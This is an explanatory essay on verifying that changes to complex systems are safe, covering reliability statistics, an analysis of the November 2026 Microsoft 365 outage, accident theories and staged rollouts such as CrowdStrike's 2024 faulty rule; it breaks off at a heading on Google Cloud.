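# Verifying the safety of changes to complex systems: lessons from human engineering organisations for AI

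## What it means to verify that a change is safe

Verifying a change to a working system means gathering evidence that the change will do what its makers intend and cause no harm. Organisations that run aircraft, power plants, banks, cloud services and AI models constantly add features, repair faults, replace parts and retrain models. Most of these changes go unnoticed, but a few cause disasters, and some of those had passed every check their makers required. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades through software testing, reliability statistics and safety regulation. People now also have to verify changes to AI models, and AI agents (AI systems that take actions, such as editing code, to reach a goal) now write many of the changes to other systems.

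### Five terms and a payment limit

Suppose a bank decides to limit each customer to sending £10,000 a day, to help prevent fraud. An engineer adds code to the payment system that totals each customer's daily payments, and a setting that holds the figure 10,000. This is a *change*, meaning any alteration to a working system, whether to its code, settings, data, hardware, procedures or the weights of an AI model (the numbers it acquires in training). Later raising the setting to 15,000 is another change, even if nobody touches the code.

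The engineer also needs a *specification*, an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. "No more than £10,000 a day" is not exact enough, because it leaves open whether the day ends at midnight in London or where the customer is, whether a refund restores part of the allowance, and whether last year's standing orders count. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) puts explicit claims first among its principles because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions, and a useful claim therefore has to name those it covers.

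*Verification* is producing evidence that the system meets a stated requirement. To verify a £10,000 payment limit, the engineer sends a payment of exactly £10,000, which should go through, and then one of a penny more, which should not. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish this from validation, which means checking whether the requirements are right. Verification can in principle be perfect, but validation can't. Validation matters because a payment limit that works exactly as specified will still stop a customer from paying a larger deposit on a house. Checking the code against the specification won't reveal this problem, because the specification requires the payment to be blocked.

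*Assurance* is justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The bank's assurance might rest on test results, an argument that the new code cannot affect salary payments, and a rehearsed rollback, which restores the system to its state before the change. Some industries set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *Certification* is a formal decision by an authorised body that the assurance is sufficient. That body may be a committee of managers at the bank, and for an airliner it is a government regulator. The decision can rest on strong evidence or very little, so how much a certificate tells you about safety depends on the assurance behind it.

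### What a passed test shows

Most software verification is testing. A unit test checks one small piece of code on its own, such as the function that compares the day's total with £10,000. An integration test checks that several pieces work together, for instance that the code enforcing the limit reads the right total from the bank's ledger. A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work or brought back an old fault.

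A passing test shows that this version gave the expected answer to these inputs in this environment. *Testing for Reliability*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, says that passing tests don't necessarily prove that a system is reliable, but failing tests generally prove that it is not.

The test environment matters more than newcomers tend to expect, because tests can miss a fault wherever that environment differs from production, the live system that real users depend on. For example, engineers often run integration tests against a lightweight imitation of a database, whose behaviour they have fixed in advance. *Availability* (2025), a paper from BCS, the British professional body for IT, lists what a test copy would have to reproduce to match production: varied user behaviour, changing network traffic, different hardware, and other companies' services.

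It can also lie in unanticipated interactions among components that each meet their own requirements, which Bloomfield and Rushby point out often cause failures in complex systems. For example, the bank's new limit might correctly refuse a payment, while an older program, as its designers intended, treats any refusal as a temporary fault and resends the payment every second. On a busy Friday the two together could overload the system, even though every unit test would still pass.

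### How often changes cause failures

In early 2025 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee asked nine banks and building societies about their IT failures. Cyprus Mail's *Britain's top banks clocked up 33 days worth of IT glitches* (2025) reports at least 158 incidents and 803 hours of unplanned outages between January 2023 and February 2025, excluding the latest failures. The two causes the banks named most often were problems at outside suppliers and planned changes to systems, according to *Resilience of banking* by the accountancy body ICAEW.

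BCS's *Top 9 Banks Letter Responses* (2025) uses the banks' replies to divide the 803 hours between changes and other causes, which the committee's totals do not do. It attributes 425 hours (53%) to changes and 282 to "events", in which an application or its underlying equipment failed without anyone having altered it. *IT Failures in Nine Banks* (Ringland and Steinmueller, 2025) also attributes about half of the outages to attempted changes.

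These shares are rough. The banks gave no details of the root cause for 51 incidents, which account for 266 hours, a third of the total. BCS counted 132 incidents that affected customers, while the committee's figure was 158. The total also counts an hour without mobile banking at a very large bank the same as an hour at a small one.

Google's long-standing estimate for its own services is higher. Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who founded its site reliability team, wrote in the 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* that changes to live systems cause roughly 70% of outages. This is a round number from one unusual company, published ten years ago without the underlying counts. It also refers to outages, while the BCS figure refers to hours. Still, changes seem to account for at least half of the trouble in both organisations, even though a British bank with fifty-year-old systems and a Californian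 search company have little in common.

Neither figure gives the chance that a given change will fail. That chance is the change failure rate, the percentage of releases that lead to a failure. The bank figures don't include the number of releases, so they can't be used to calculate it. A bank that makes 20,000 changes a year and has 40 outages, half of them caused by changes, has a change failure rate of only one in a thousand. Its checkers have to find 20 bad changes among the 20,000, and a checker who approved every change would be right 99.9% of the time.

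### What failure-free running can prove

Even if the new limit passes its tests, goes live and nothing bad happens, it may still contain faults that nothing has triggered yet. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, starts from the observation that software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the beginning. Many are latent defects, which do no harm until a particular event or combination of conditions triggers a failure. The failures look random because the inputs come from the outside world and are unpredictable.

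If each input has the same small chance p of producing a failure, and K inputs arrive every hour, the chance of getting through T hours without a failure is (1 − p)^(KT). This is very nearly e^(−λT), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

If the system runs for T hours without a failure, the observer can rule out any λ that would make such a run less than 5% likely, but can't conclude that λ is zero. The chance of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT), which equals 0.05 when λT = ln 20, or about 3. So with 95% confidence, the true failure rate is below 3/T. After a thousand hours without a failure, the observer can be 95% confident only that the system fails less than three times per thousand hours on average, which is less than about once a fortnight.

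Aviation requires a rate of no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby derive this figure from the rule that such a failure should not be expected in the working life of an aircraft type, which for a modern type means between 100 million and a billion flights of about ninety minutes each. To show this rate from failure-free testing alone, 3/T must equal one in a billion, so the test time T must be 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli use a stricter example of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single copy of the system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

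Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises. If an observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the probability that the next s hours will also be free of failure is t/(t + s). This is one half when s equals t, so a thousand hours without a failure give even odds of another thousand. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must have almost that much confidence in the system before testing begins.

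Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, because testing first finds the faults that often cause failures and leaves those that rarely do. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

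Bloomfield and Rushby explain why airliners are very safe by pointing out that nobody assures an aircraft by testing alone. Engineers also study the design closely enough to justify the belief that it has few faults or none, and testing then supports that belief. This seems right, but the difficulty then becomes putting a number on the belief. The airliner software guidance that Littlewood and Strigini examined set no numerical target for software errors because its drafters did not trust any method of estimating them. It called for good practice and documentation instead, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance needed. They preferred to design the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software being nearly perfect. They cited British nuclear guidance under which an assessor could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less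 than once in 10,000 demands.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier work and stood by its main point, but granted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. They added that with enough simulated hours, the test equipment becomes the weak spot, including whatever decides whether an answer is correct.

### What survives a change

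So far we have assumed that the system does not change. Now suppose the bank installs a new version of its payment software on 10,000 machines and runs it for a week (168 hours) without a failure. That gives 1.68 million machine-hours of evidence, and the 3/T bound comes to about 1.8 failures per million machine-hours. This is still compatible with three failures across the same machines in the following week. The evidence also amounts to only about 192 machine-years, so a fault that appears on average once in 5,000 machine-years would have a 96% chance of staying hidden during the week.

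Even this bound holds only if the machines fail independently. Identical copies share every design fault, and a single trigger, such as a malformed message from another bank or a date that the code mishandles, can reach all of them at once. If the failure would affect every machine together, the bank has in effect watched one system for 168 hours. The bound is then 3/168 per hour, or about one failure every 56 hours, ten thousand times weaker.

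Writing the software several times would not make the versions fail independently. In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini say this is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so a programmer is more likely to get an input wrong if another programmer did. When errors are correlated in this way, two checkers tend to miss the same faults, and the second check adds less assurance than it seems to.

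The bound also holds only if conditions stay the same. A week in the middle of the month includes no payday or year end, so the bank has learned almost nothing about how its new limit works on those days.

Even if the old version ran for three years without trouble, its record is strictly not evidence about the new one, because those hours measured a different program. T starts again at zero, even when the change is a repair. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing it cause a failure. They report evidence that, for some large systems with a long enough history of fixes, the next fix is as likely to make the software less reliable as more reliable.

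The strict reading goes too far, though. An engineer who changes the colour of a button can still rely on three years of evidence about the ledger, given a reason to think that the change cannot affect it. According to Google, past behaviour predicts future behaviour if nothing changes, or if someone can describe all the changes well enough to allow for the uncertainty each one adds. A test that passes both before and after the change removes a little of that uncertainty, and design can remove more. Littlewood and Strigini recommend keeping the interactions among parts simple, for example by putting separate functions on separate hardware or by using memory protection so that one program cannot overwrite another's data. If the bank's limit runs as a separate program that can only answer yes or no, most of the old evidence about the ledger's arithmetic still applies, but the evidence about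 speed does not, because every payment now has to wait for an answer.

The organisation's own record is also some evidence that its next change will be safe. If a way of working has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty successful releases, that chance is 21/22, which leaves about a 5% chance that the twenty-first will fail. This estimate also depends on the twenty-first release being similar to the others, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

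Bloomfield and Rushby are more hopeful about combining evidence. Suppose engineers have studied a system's design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that after n hours without failure, the engineers can expect about 10n more, while an observer with no prior knowledge could expect only n. Ten thousand hours of testing could therefore justify the first hundred thousand hours of service, which would in turn support the next stage. But this too assumes that the future resembles the past, and they list software updates among the things such an argument must address. Whether the calculation can be trusted also depends on where the 95% comes from. It might come from careful analysis, from formal proof (a mathematical argument, checked by computer, that a program meets its specification), or from the team having got used to its changes working.

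That leaves four questions, which we can answer better by studying real changes than by arithmetic. Can anyone certify that a change is safe, or only that people followed the steps? How do failures get past checks that competent engineers designed to catch them? What does each method of verification show, and what are its limits? Could AI, which can read more code and run more tests than any team of people, provide the assurance that human-run processes lack, or would it miss the same faults?

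## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026: a defect that testing missed

In July 2026 Microsoft put a software fix on the servers that connect users to Microsoft 365, its package of email, documents and workplace tools. The fix passed its tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without visible harm. On 12 November it brought down email for many customers for almost 24 hours. Microsoft later explained in some detail what it had tested and why the tests missed the fault, which makes the outage a good case for studying how failures get past competent engineers.

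### From the July fix to the November outage

These servers are gateways, which receive each request from a phone or laptop and pass it to the right service. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final account, dated 20 November, traces the outage to a latent defect in the version of Windows that runs the gateways for Exchange Online, the email service behind Outlook. Ordinary copies of Windows did not contain the defect. It arrived in July with a fix for an earlier problem, according to a preliminary report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

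The defect caused lock contention. When several parts of a program need the same data, a lock gives them access one at a time so that they don't corrupt it, and the rest wait. If requests arrive faster than the lock lets them through, the queue keeps growing. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the contention exhausted a server's processor and memory, and was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. More cores can work on more requests at once, so more requests compete for the same lock.

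None of this mattered under light load, but then three conditions combined. Planned maintenance had taken nearly 14% of gateway capacity out of service, according to the preliminary report. Just after 8pm in New York on 11 November, a problem with Teams, Microsoft's chat and video service, made its traffic switch automatically to the Exchange gateways. Microsoft runs two gateway systems of different design so that one can cover for the other, and the switch worked as intended. Over the next 15 hours a few scattered servers failed, and Microsoft had little idea of any larger problem, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026). The third condition was the heavier traffic of the North American working day. Exchange Online began to fail at 16:20 UTC on 12 November, late morning in New York, and in under two hours more than 80% of the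 gateways had stopped responding.

The disruption lasted until 16:10 UTC the next day, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved twelve hours later, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). The outage also affected Teams, file storage, the Copilot assistant, and Intune and Defender, which administrators use to manage and protect their organisations' computers. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports from the two days, including one about doctors who could not send patients updates about changes to their medication.

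Microsoft investigated itself, whereas a separate body would normally investigate an air crash, and its explanation changed. During the outage it blamed an earlier upgrade to network capacity. In the preliminary report of 15 November it attributed the missing 14% to an unrelated problem from the day before, and only in the final report did it give planned maintenance as the reason. This casts little doubt on the July defect, which both reports describe, but it is a reason to be careful with anything a company says about an outage in the first few days.

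### How the failure spread

When a gateway stopped responding, Microsoft's systems sent its users to gateways that still worked. Normally this means users barely notice when one server in a hundred breaks. Here the remaining gateways had the same defect, and the extra traffic made them more likely to trigger it. When they failed too, their load moved to even fewer machines. This is a cascading failure, which spreads because the parts still working take on the load of those that failed.

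Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 gateways, each built to handle 1,000 requests a second, and that the defect makes a gateway seize up above 750.

| Situation | Requests per second | Gateways working | Requests per gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary peak | 60,000 | 100 | 600 |
| Peak, with maintenance | 60,000 | 86 | 698 |
| Peak, with Teams traffic | 66,000 | 100 | 660 |
| Quiet hour, with maintenance and Teams | 46,000 | 86 | 535 |
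| All three conditions together | 66,000 | 86 | 767 |
| After 10 gateways fail | 66,000 | 76 | 868 |
| After 66 gateways fail | 66,000 | 20 | 3,300 |

Any two of the conditions leave every gateway below 750 requests a second. All three together bring the load to 767, which a healthy gateway could carry easily but a defective one can't. This fits Microsoft's statement that the combination was within normal operating limits and would have done no harm without the defect. The collapse also speeds up, because each failure adds more load to each remaining gateway than the last one did. The first failure adds only 9 requests a second to each, but the failure that reduces the number of gateways from 21 to 20 adds 157.

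In the real system, higher load made lock contention more likely, but there was no such sharp threshold. That would explain why a few servers failed during the 15 quiet hours without bringing down the rest.

In the example, 86 gateways can carry 64,500 of the 66,000 requests, so the operator could stop the cascade at the start by refusing the other 1,500, or about 2%. Engineers call this load shedding. If the operator waits, the share it has to refuse rises quickly as more gateways fail. The last 20 gateways can carry only 15,000 requests, so the operator would have to refuse 77% of the traffic to keep them running.

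As another defence, Microsoft divides its infrastructure into capacity units, with gaps between regions that should keep a failure in one from reaching the next. These gaps did not stop the cascade, because of what Microsoft called a separate issue. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) lists the failed containment system as a cause of the outage, alongside the software bug and the reduced capacity. With working barriers, the same bug might have affected only one region.

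### Why recovery took a day

Engineers took three hours to work out that the load was high because so many servers were out of service, and that demand had not risen. They restarted servers, tried to bypass the failing components and moved traffic around. Some servers came back, received the waiting traffic and failed again. In the example, restarting ten gateways when 20 are running would give each of the 30 a load of 2,200 requests a second, nearly three times what it can handle. Microsoft's automated recovery was not designed for such a widespread failure, and the company eventually restored service in stages, checking at each stage that the servers stayed up.

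Microsoft's engineers tried the usual emergency measure after a bad change, a rollback of recent updates, but it had no effect because the faulty update was months old. Charles Lamanna, who runs the company's workplace software, said that feature flags (switches that turn a piece of code on or off) could not quickly reverse the change either. Constantin reports that engineers instead wrote a new update that returned the affected Windows code to its earlier behaviour. They began installing it about 15 hours after the first serious alert.

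Rollback therefore protects an organisation best when a fault appears soon after the change that caused it. After three months, no one change is the obvious cause. The company has also made many other changes by then, and some may depend on the one it wants to remove.

### Why the tests passed

Microsoft tested the July fix under load, but only on older and weaker machines. It normally tests this way to see whether an update will overwhelm the weakest equipment in its data centres. This works when the danger is running out of processing power, because a stronger machine can cope with anything a weaker one can. But this defect involved lock contention, which affects the newest machines most, so the conditions the engineers thought were the worst case were close to the best case.

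Lamanna said that the simulated traffic in the company's laboratories also did not reflect the traffic the servers later received in production. This lesson is not new, since BCS's list of things a test copy has to reproduce includes both changing network traffic and different hardware. But it is hard to apply, because a company with several generations of servers and hundreds of millions of users can't reproduce all of that in a laboratory, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

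A load test might have caught the defect, even if nobody had foreseen that Teams would switch gateways during maintenance on a busy morning. All three conditions raised the load on each gateway, so engineers could have increased the load on one of the newest machines until something broke. In the example, the machine would have seized up well before reaching its intended 1,000 requests a second. But Microsoft said that the Teams traffic changed the pattern of requests, so a test with ordinary email traffic might have missed the defect even on the right hardware. Replaying recorded traffic would not entirely solve this, because recordings made before the switch would contain no Teams traffic on those gateways.

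Testing gets harder when the conditions don't all affect the same quantity. Twenty conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 1,048,576 ways. A tester who settles for covering every combination of three conditions has 9,120 to cover. This takes fewer than 9,120 runs, because each run sets all 20 conditions and so covers 1,140 of the combinations at once, but the tester still has to identify the right 20 conditions.

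After laboratory testing, Microsoft released the fix to production gradually over several weeks and saw no problems. A gradual release can reveal only faults whose triggers occur during it, and this trigger did not occur until November. The months without failures that followed the release were also weak evidence that the fix was safe. Every gateway shared the defect, so they count as one system, and by the 3/T bound, 100 days without a failure rule out only failures that occur more often than about once a month.

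### Which repairs would have helped

*Microsoft declared an internal 'Code Red' after historic M365 outage* (Hale, 2026) reports on the company's response. Microsoft's planned next steps run into 2027, and some had no date when it issued the final report. The emergency update has already dealt with the July defect, but it would not prevent the next defect. The other weaknesses Microsoft described need different repairs, most of which would not have found this defect.

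| Repair | Effect on the July defect | Effect on other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Load tests on the newest hardware | Would probably have caught it, if the load went high enough | Would catch faults that get worse with more cores |
| Test traffic closer to production | Might have caught it, if the mix included Teams | Would catch faults that depend on the kind of request |
| Working barriers between regions | Would have limited the damage | Would limit any failure that spreads by overload |
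| Recovery tools built for very broad failures | Would have shortened the outage | Would help whenever returning servers face a backlog |
| A way to switch off months-old changes | Would have sped up the fix, once engineers knew the cause | Would help with any defect that stays hidden for long |

Microsoft should run better load tests, but the barriers are probably more valuable because they don't depend on anyone guessing what the next defect will be. The barriers also had a hidden fault, however. A barrier needed only in rare emergencies gets little use, so the only way to learn beforehand whether it works is to cause a failure deliberately and see where the failure stops.

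### What accident researchers would make of it

Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether organisations can prevent accidents like this one. In *Human Error* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason distinguished mistakes by people at the controls, which do harm at once, from faults that designers and managers leave in a system long before an accident. He later called the second kind latent conditions. In his best-known image, each layer of defence is a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

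Much of the Microsoft case fits Reason's account. The July defect, the choice of test hardware and the faulty regional barriers all lay hidden for months. But in Reason's account an operator usually makes the final mistake, and nothing suggests that anyone did so on 12 November. His image of defences as slices of cheese also treats them as passive, whereas Microsoft's automatic redistribution of traffic was a defence that spread the failure from server to server. An engineer who counted it as just another layer of protection would have thought the system safer than it was.

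Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and other fields, went further in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He argued that complex systems always contain a changing mixture of faults, and keep running because they have spare capacity and people who work around the problems. A disaster needs several faults together, so he thought it wrong to single out one as the root cause. Microsoft ordinarily ran with a seventh of the gateways out of service, which is a good example of a complex system running despite its faults.

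In its final report, Microsoft singles out the defect as the cause and treats the three conditions as normal. Cook would reply that the defect had been harmless for three months and that the outage required the conditions as much as the defect. Microsoft is right to target the defect rather than the conditions, because it can't stop doing maintenance or move Americans' email use to the night. Cook's view gives better advice about what to do next, because a company that only removes the defect leaves any weaknesses in its barriers and recovery tools. His theory is hard to test, however, because investigators look for hidden faults after disasters and seldom after quiet days, when they would presumably also find many.

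The American sociologist Charles Perrow made a stronger claim in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity here means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't readily see. Tight coupling means that one event follows another quickly, with little slack to intervene. He also warned that adding safety devices can make things worse, because each one adds new interactions.

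Microsoft's two gateway systems illustrate that warning. They were independent until Teams needed help, and the arrangement for helping it connected them. The coupling was also tight, since most of the gateways were lost in under two hours, before engineers understood what was happening. Still, one accident can't show that accidents are inevitable. If a load test on newer machines would have caught the defect, this outage was avoidable, and Perrow's defenders have to argue instead that another would have happened eventually, which may be true but is a much weaker claim to offer an engineer.

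Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley answered Perrow by studying organisations that seemed unlikely to be safe, including US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These had gone for long periods with very few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this to constant training, people checking each other's work, and a habit of letting whoever knew most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who worked with Roberts, stressed that such organisations treat small failures as signs of larger problems.

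On this view, Microsoft had a chance to catch the problem during the 15 hours when isolated servers were failing. A carrier crew that saw unexplained faults on several aircraft would probably stop and find out why. The warning is easier to recognise in hindsight, because a company with an enormous number of servers loses some every day, and its engineers would have little time for other work if they treated each loss as the start of a disaster. But they might have noticed that several gateways of one type were failing in the same way soon after their traffic changed.

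The disagreement is hard to settle, partly because an organisation that very rarely has accidents looks the same for decades as one that can't have them. Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation. He found a history of close calls, some of which safety measures had helped to cause, and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow's theory. Microsoft also has less freedom to stop and investigate than the organisations the Berkeley group studied. An aircraft carrier can stop launching aircraft when its crew is unsure, and people accept the delay, but email customers expect the service to keep running.

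### The other outages that week

The day after Microsoft's servers failed, US air traffic control, one of the Berkeley group's examples, was also overloaded. About 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds saturated the communications network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. This was the longest such stop in 25 years, according to Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Hochstein's *Incidents in the news* (2026) reports the leading hypothesis that installing a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, triggered the overload. Grounding flights is a severe form of load shedding, which in this case kept passengers safe but stopped the service for an afternoon.

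Hochstein, an engineer who writes about software failures, lists nine incidents between 12 and 17 November. At Workday, which runs payroll and staff records for other companies, services at a disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the production databases and left the data inconsistent. The site was meant to protect against failures of the live system, so this was another defence that caused harm. At the National Security Agency (NSA), a patch for security holes in PHP, a widely used programming language, slowed the classified internal network. Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Hochstein found no details of what went wrong at United Airlines, Marriott or the AI company Anthropic.

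At least four of the nine incidents seem to have begun with a change: Microsoft's fix, the FAA's router, the NSA's patch and Apple's update. That is close to the share BCS found for the British banks' outage hours, about half, but nine incidents that happened to make the news are a poor sample.

### Did a rush to patch AI-found flaws cause the outages?

Some people in Washington saw a common cause. AI tools now find security flaws faster than companies can fix them, and Senator Mark Warner blamed organisations that were racing to install patches. This explanation is plausible because companies have less time for testing when they must fix a serious flaw before attackers use it. Each extra patch is also another change that might go wrong.

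The volume of patches does seem to have grown. CrowdStrike's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) counts 130 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's monthly security release for May. NSFOCUS, another security company, counted 622 for July. Two monthly counts from different companies aren't enough to establish a trend, and neither shows how many of the flaws AI had found.

There is little evidence linking the November outages to vulnerability fixes. Hochstein notes that Wall Street executives and the NSA told Congress that the failures were related to such fixes, but the NSA's own outage is the only one on his list that was explicitly reported that way. The others may also have involved patches, since an "internal update" could be almost anything. Microsoft's outage, by far the largest, is a poor example of haste because the company had spent several weeks releasing the July fix. Microsoft also said during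 the outage that the problem had nothing to do with AI.

The timing could also be chance. Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of outages, logged 6.4 million in the United States in the week to 17 November, four times the usual total of about 1.6 million. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) attributes nearly 3.9 million of these to Microsoft. Without them, the total would have been about 2.5 million, which is high but not extraordinary.

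Downdetector records slightly more than one large US outage a week on average, counting an outage as large if it draws over 50,000 reports about one company in a day. That week had four. If large outages struck independently at this average rate, a week with four or more would occur by chance once or twice a year. The past year had at least three such weeks, as Christmas week and a week in June each had more than four large outages. Outages may therefore cluster slightly more than they would by chance, but a week like this can happen without a special cause. Mark Giles, the research director at Downdetector's parent company, called it a bit of a coincidence. He also said that, excluding the pandemic years, outages in the company's American and British data have been falling since about 2022.

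That trend counts against the idea that patching is already making services less reliable overall, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Downdetector counts complaints and doesn't identify their causes, so failures from rushed patches could be rising while other kinds fall faster. It would also miss a failure like the NSA's, which happened on a network the public can't use. Coincidence seems the better explanation for the week as a whole, though the NSA's patch is a real example of what Warner was worried about.

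The pressure will probably continue, and slowing down carries its own risk. NSFOCUS reported that attackers were already exploiting two of the flaws fixed in July's release when Microsoft published it. An organisation that spends three weeks checking such a patch remains exposed to a known attack during that time, and Microsoft's experience suggests that even a careful release over several weeks can miss a defect that is triggered only months later.

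## CrowdStrike, Google Cloud and Cloudflare: releasing changes in stages

Releasing changes in stages is one of the best protections software companies have, because it can catch faults that testing missed while they affect only a few machines. It can also miss them, though, as when Microsoft spread the release of its July fix over several weeks and still didn't find the defect. CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare all released their code in stages, and all three had worldwide outages between July 2024 and December 2025. Each time, the failure spread through settings or data that the company sent everywhere at once.

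### How a staged rollout works

A staged rollout begins with a small group of machines or users, which engineers call a canary. Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, tries new software first on its own employees' traffic, then on a growing percentage of customers, starting with non-paying ones. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), each team must define in advance which measurements will show success or failure, how the release will widen, and what happens if it fails. An automated system checks the measurements at each step and, if a step fails, stops the release and begins a rollback without waiting for a person.

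Writing the criteria in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. *Moving Faster by Not Breaking Things* (Sheehy and Reed, 2025) describes this practice at Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare. In its example, an engineer predicts that a change will increase memory use by 5% and make responses 10 to 30 milliseconds faster. The engineer also decides to halt the rollout if responses become 50 milliseconds slower, and to reverse it if memory use grows by more than 2 gigabytes. The measurements have to cover side effects too. A change meant to save memory might also affect the code that sets up encrypted connections, and an engineer who measured only memory would miss any failed connections.

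Engineers can also miss a fault if they look only at measurements for all machines combined. Suppose 1% of requests normally fail, and a change doubles that rate on the 1% of machines that have it. The failure rate across all machines rises from 1% to 1.01%, which nobody would notice. Comparing the changed machines with the unchanged ones at the same moment shows a clear difference, 2% against 1%.

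### How many machines the first group needs

If a fault affects each machine with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once among n machines is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a fault that affects one machine in 1,000, that chance is 9.5% with 100 machines and 63% with 1,000. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 machines, because 0.999^3,000 is about 0.05. This is the same calculation as the 3/T bound, with machines in place of hours.

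It takes a group of 300,000 machines to reveal a fault that strikes one in 100,000. The expected number of broken machines is still only about three, because the group grows as the fault gets rarer. So it makes sense to widen a release in steps. Ten machines are enough to reveal a fault that breaks every machine, and later, larger stages can reveal rarer faults, which break a smaller share of the machines.

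The calculation assumes that someone recognises the first failure as a result of the change. Suppose one machine in 500 crashes on an ordinary day. Among 3,000 machines, the company should expect six crashes without the fault and nine with it, but nine or more would occur by chance on about 15% of ordinary days. To keep the risks of a false alarm and of missing the fault at 5% each, the company would need about 27,000 machines.

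More machines don't help if the trigger is absent, because p is then zero for each machine. The trigger was absent while Microsoft released its July fix.

### CrowdStrike and the 21st field

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, whose "sensor" program watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike occasionally updates the sensor with new code. It also sends out rules, which are data files that tell the existing code what to look for, and it releases these far more quickly than new code.

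In February 2024 a new version of the sensor added a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to that version, in which the file defining the new type listed 21 fields that a rule could examine but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. All the rules in CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there. The stress test in March used a rule meant to match every possible value, so the sensor again didn't read the field. CrowdStrike then released four rules to customers in March and April, and they worked as expected.

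On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which looked for a specific value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator had checked both rules, but against the definition that wrongly listed 21 fields. The tool used to write the rules was based on the same definition, so the validator repeated the tool's error. When the sensor applied the rule that used the 21st field, it read past the end of its list of 20 values, reached an invalid memory address and crashed Windows.

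CrowdStrike released the rules partly because the earlier ones had worked, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knows only that four out of four rules have worked should put the chance that a fifth will work at 5/6. Even that was too high here, because the new rule used a field that none of the others had used.

The sensor had also passed Microsoft's certification programme for Windows drivers, for which CrowdStrike tests each new sensor with the latest rule files at the time. Certification therefore gave little assurance about a rule written five months later, although that rule could change what the certified code did.

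CrowdStrike released new sensor code first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rules skipped these stages because they were meant to respond to new threats quickly, and CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data, not code. The bad rule was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Tokar (2026), in *The 21st Field*, cites Microsoft's estimate that it affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of Windows machines but many of them in critical services.

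Withdrawing the rule protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not fix those that had already crashed. It took until 29 July to get about 99% of sensors back online. A rollback works only on machines that can still receive it, which is a strong reason to keep the first group small. This fault appeared the next time Windows reported activity on one of the message channels, so a few test machines would have revealed it almost at once. If CrowdStrike had started with one customer machine in 1,000, about 8,500 would have crashed.

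CrowdStrike has since added a check that the two counts match, tests that put a specific value in every field, and a safeguard against reading past the end of the list. It also tests every new rule, then releases it to successively larger groups, waiting after each one.

### Google Cloud and the blank policy

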